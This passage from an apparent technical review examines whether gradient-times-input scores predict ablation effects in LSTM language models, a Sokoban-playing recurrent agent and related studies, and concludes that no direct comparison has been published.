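In a follow-up study, *Mechanisms for Handling Nested Dependencies in Neural-Network Language Models and Humans*, Lakretz, Hupkes and colleagues (2020) came closest to testing the plain score. They repeated the ablations in an Italian LSTM of the same size and in 19 more that they trained from different random starting points. In each network, they ranked all 1,300 units by the effect of zeroing them one at a time, then zeroed the top unit, the top two, and so on up to the top ten.

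For sentences with a plural subject and a singular noun before the verb, every network's accuracy fell to chance after fewer than four units were removed, and average accuracy reached chance after two. Removing more units took accuracy below chance, because the networks then favoured the singular form. The sparse mechanism therefore extends beyond one English model, but its form varies. Unit 815, the most important in the first Italian network, takes negative values for one grammatical number and positive values for the other, so zeroing it affects both.

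For the top ten units, Lakretz and colleagues also multiplied each weight to the output layer by the unit's mean activity one step before the verb. They describe this product as the unit's effective weight, but it is also an average gradient-times-input score. As with the ball-in-maze robot, the gradient is simply the output weight w, which is the same for every sentence:

```
average of (h × w)  =  (average of h) × w
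```

In the first Italian network, only the four units with the highest ablation ranks had clearly different products for singular and plural verb forms. The mean product decreased from the first-ranked unit to the tenth, both in this network and on average over all 20 networks. So among these units, larger last-step scores went with larger ablation effects.

The comparison has a serious selection problem because it covers only ten units per network, and Lakretz and colleagues chose all of them for their large ablation effects. It therefore could not include a unit with a large score and no effect. They report a trend but no correlation coefficient. The scores also cover only hidden units that feed the output layer at the last step, where the gradient is easiest to trust, so the comparison does not test scores for cell states, the first layer or earlier words.

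### Cell state and hidden state in a Sokoban agent

In the puzzle game Sokoban, a player pushes boxes onto targets in a grid, and a wrong push can make the level impossible to solve. In *Planning in a recurrent neural network that plays Sokoban*, Taufeeque, Quirke and colleagues (2024) trained an agent with 1.29 million parameters on 900,000 levels. The agent has three convolutional LSTM layers with 32 channels each, and each channel has a value at every square of the grid. The network updates all three layers three times before every move, and each round of updates is called a tick.

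Taufeeque, Tucker and colleagues (2025), in *Path Channels and Plan Extension Kernels*, replaced parts of this network's state with their averages. They did so at the first tick of every move, in all three layers at once, and measured how far the agent's performance fell:

| Component replaced by its average | Drop in performance |
|---|---|
| Forget gate | 2.66% |
| Cell state from the previous tick | 21.28% |
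| Hidden state | 100% |
| Input gate, candidate values or output gate (each separately) | 100% |

The agent solved no levels when the hidden state was set to its average, but it kept almost four fifths of its performance when the previous cell state was set to its average instead. The cell state still varied normally at the second and third ticks, so the experiment tests only what the cells carry from one move to the next. The agent evidently keeps its plan from move to move mainly in the hidden state.

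The cells could still have large gradient-times-input scores, because the full cell score includes both their average level and their effect through the hidden state at the same tick. Suppose a cell at the end of a move contributes 0.9 through the hidden state and 0.1 through the next cell value. Its full score is 1.0, but the ablation in the table leaves the hidden state unchanged, so it affects only the 0.1.

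The score that matches this experiment uses only the value that the cell passes on, measured from its average c̄:

```
(c_{n-1} − c̄) · f_n · ∂y/∂c_n
```

Here n is the first tick of a move and f_n is the forget gate at that tick. A high full score for the cell at the previous tick therefore does not show that the network needs the cell as memory.

The result also depends on this network's unusual output gate, which uses a tanh instead of a sigmoid and so ranges from −1 to 1. In an ordinary LSTM, the output gate is positive, so the hidden value always has the same sign as the cell value. Here the gate can set both the sign and the size of the hidden value even if the cell hardly changes. In the English language model, by contrast, units 776 and 988 hold the subject's number in the cell state itself, so replacing the previous cell state with its average at every word would presumably erase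 it.

Even in the Sokoban agent, the cell state matters for some tasks. A drop of 21 per cent is not negligible, and the forget gates matter in a few channels that build up the signal for the next action. Some units in a state may still matter even when averaging the whole state has a small effect.

### Channels that hold the plan and channels that choose the move

Taufeeque and colleagues also examined the agent's 96 hidden channels by eye and classified 59 as path channels, which are active on squares where the agent or a box will later move in a particular direction. The other 37 mostly hold short-term information, including the next action.

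To test this classification, they set a channel's previous value to zero and let the network recompute its current value from the observation and the other channels. This removes the channel's long-term memory but leaves its short-term function largely intact. The solve rate fell by 57.6 per cent when they did this to all the path channels and by 10.5 per cent when they did it to the other channels. To control for the number of channels, they repeated the test on random sets of 37 path channels, and the solve rate fell by 41.3 per cent.

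Four of the 37 channels whose memory mattered less pass the chosen action to the output network. By changing the current values of these four channels, Taufeeque and colleagues could make the agent take a different action in 99.7 per cent of cases. A gradient-times-input score for the chosen action's logit at the last tick would probably rank them very highly, and that ranking would be correct for that moment. But their values from the previous move matter little, because the network recomputes them from the plan. To find the channels that hold the plan, one would have to compute scores and run ablations at earlier moves.

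The Sokoban studies also show that measuring the information a unit carries is a poor substitute for measuring its effect. In 2024, Taufeeque and colleagues trained probes to predict the agent's future from its internal state, then changed the state to alter each probe's prediction. A probe for the direction of the boxes had an F1 score, a combined measure of precision and recall, of 86.4 per cent, and the changes redirected the agent in up to 82.5 per cent of cases. A probe for which box the agent would move next had an F1 score of 74.2 per cent, but the changes worked in at most 15.1 per cent of cases.

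### Ranking cells by their response to test signals

Other researchers have ranked LSTM units without gradients and checked the rankings by ablation. In *Response Characterization for Auditing Cell Dynamics in Long Short-term Memory Networks*, Hasani, Amini and colleagues (2018) used a method from engineering. They isolated each cell with its own input and recurrent weights, fed it simple test signals and recorded its output. From these recordings they measured the delta response, which is the change in output after the input jumps from 0 to 1, and the sine amplitude, which is the size of the output's oscillation when the input is a sine wave.

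They then ablated each cell in LSTMs with 128 cells, trained on four tasks: recognising handwritten digits pixel by pixel, forecasting share prices, forecasting carbon dioxide levels and predicting the structure of proteins. In the digit and carbon dioxide networks, ablating cells with larger responses tended to do more damage. In the share-price network, this held mostly for cells with extreme responses. In the protein network, ablating any cell did about the same damage.

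Hasani and colleagues count the protein result as a success because the responses had predicted roughly equal contributions. Their summary figures make this doubtful. The responses varied more in the protein network (sine amplitudes of 0.68 ± 0.22), where they predicted nothing, than in the carbon dioxide network (0.27 ± 0.04), where they predicted the damage.

The plots of damage against response show moving averages over 23 cells, which can hide large errors for single cells, and Hasani and colleagues report no correlation coefficients. The method is also open to a theoretical objection, because a cell's response to a test signal does not depend on its weights to the output or to other cells. If all those weights are zero, the cell can respond strongly and still have no effect on the network, and its gradient-times-input score would be zero.

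The study also found that average amplitude fell roughly in proportion to 1/N as the number of cells N increased from 32 to 320. Equal amplitudes in networks of different sizes therefore need not indicate equal importance. Layer width has a similar effect on gradient scores.

### Units grouped by timescale

*Mapping the Timescale Organization of Neural Language Models* (Chien, Zhang and Honey, 2020) measured how long each unit of the English language model retains information about earlier words. The study gave the model the same words after two different beginnings, the original one and one taken from elsewhere in the text, and recorded how quickly each unit's two activations converged. A unit's timescale is roughly the number of words it takes for the difference between these activations to halve.

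Of the 635 second-layer units whose timescales could be measured, about 70 per cent had timescales under three words and about 13 per cent had timescales over seven. Units 776 and 988, whose removal badly harms agreement, had timescales of only about three words and ranked 129th by timescale. Unit 1150 had a timescale of about seven words and ranked 64th. Ranking units by timescale would therefore put more than a hundred ahead of the two that matter most for this task.

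Chien and colleagues then singled out two groups with relatively long timescales. Nine "controller" units have strong connections to one another and to the gates of other units. Ten "integrator" units have the longest timescales and more ordinary connections. Chien and colleagues ablated each group and compared the loss in the probability of the correct next word with the loss from ablating the same number of random units. The table gives the difference in standard deviations (Cohen's d), where a negative number means that the group did more damage than the random units:

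| Group ablated | All words | Last word of each sentence |
|---|---|---|
| Controllers | −4.85 | 0.67 |
| Integrators | 2.50 | −0.34 |

Over all words, removing the controllers did more damage than removing random units, and removing the integrators did less. At the last word of a sentence, the order reversed. A score averaged over the whole text would hide this reversal, so both the scoring and the ablation need to account for position in the sentence.

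The integrators' effect on last words is small, and Chien and colleagues describe the analysis as preliminary. The standard deviations come from 100 batches of text, so a difference of many standard deviations was consistent across texts, but this does not show how unusual the group is among all possible groups of nine or ten units. The measure is a change in probability, so it also gives little weight to words that the network predicts with near certainty.

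### The missing comparison

There appears to be no published study that correlates the gradient-times-input scores of hidden and cell units with their ablation effects in a trained recurrent network. That holds for units of one layer and, above all, for comparisons across layers. The existing studies bear on the question to different degrees:

| Study | Basis of the ranking | Ablation | How directly it bears on the question |
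|---|---|---|---|
| Lakretz and colleagues (Italian) | Output weight times mean activity | Single units | Closely, but only for ten preselected units and the last step |
| Lu and colleagues, with the English ablations | Influence along paths | Single units | Fairly closely, but with a different gradient measure and only for the top two units |
| Taufeeque and colleagues | Inspection of channels | Whole states and groups of channels | Indirectly, as a warning about cell scores |
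| Hasani and colleagues | Response to test signals | Single cells | Weakly, because it uses no gradients |
| Chien and colleagues | Timescale and connections | Groups of units | Weakly, because it uses neither gradients nor single ablations |

The ball-in-maze study does not include ablations, and the study of the Hierarchical Reasoning Model does not report gradient-times-input scores. The direct measurements of the estimate's error come from transformers.

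Recent work has come close to this question but has not answered it. *Gate Initialisation versus Recurrent Dropout and Zoneout in Learning Long Dependencies* (2026) records gradients in LSTMs and GRUs during training. These gradients measure how sensitive the final hidden state is to inputs at different distances, but not how much each unit contributes.

*LLM Forensics* (2026) compares gradient-times-activation scores with interventions, but in transformers and for features that sparse autoencoders extract. The scores were computed for the difference between French and English logits. In one late layer of a model with 8 billion parameters, three features were among the 20 highest-scoring on 92, 92 and 68 per cent of prompts, but intervening on them did not control the model's language effectively. According to the paper, these features help produce the French output after an earlier part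 of the model has already determined the language. Units in the last layer of a recurrent network could likewise have high scores even if they only pass on the result of an earlier computation.

The English language model would suit the missing comparison well, because Lakretz and colleagues have already zeroed each of its units and a backward pass would give the scores for every unit and word in a sentence. At the last step, the second layer's hidden scores must match the effects of zeroing at that step, so comparing them would test nothing. Comparisons for the cell states, the earlier words and the first layer would be informative. All the number and syntax units that Lakretz and colleagues identified in this model are in the second layer, so a simple check across layers is whether any first-layer unit outranks units 776 and 988 in sentences with an intervening noun; none should.
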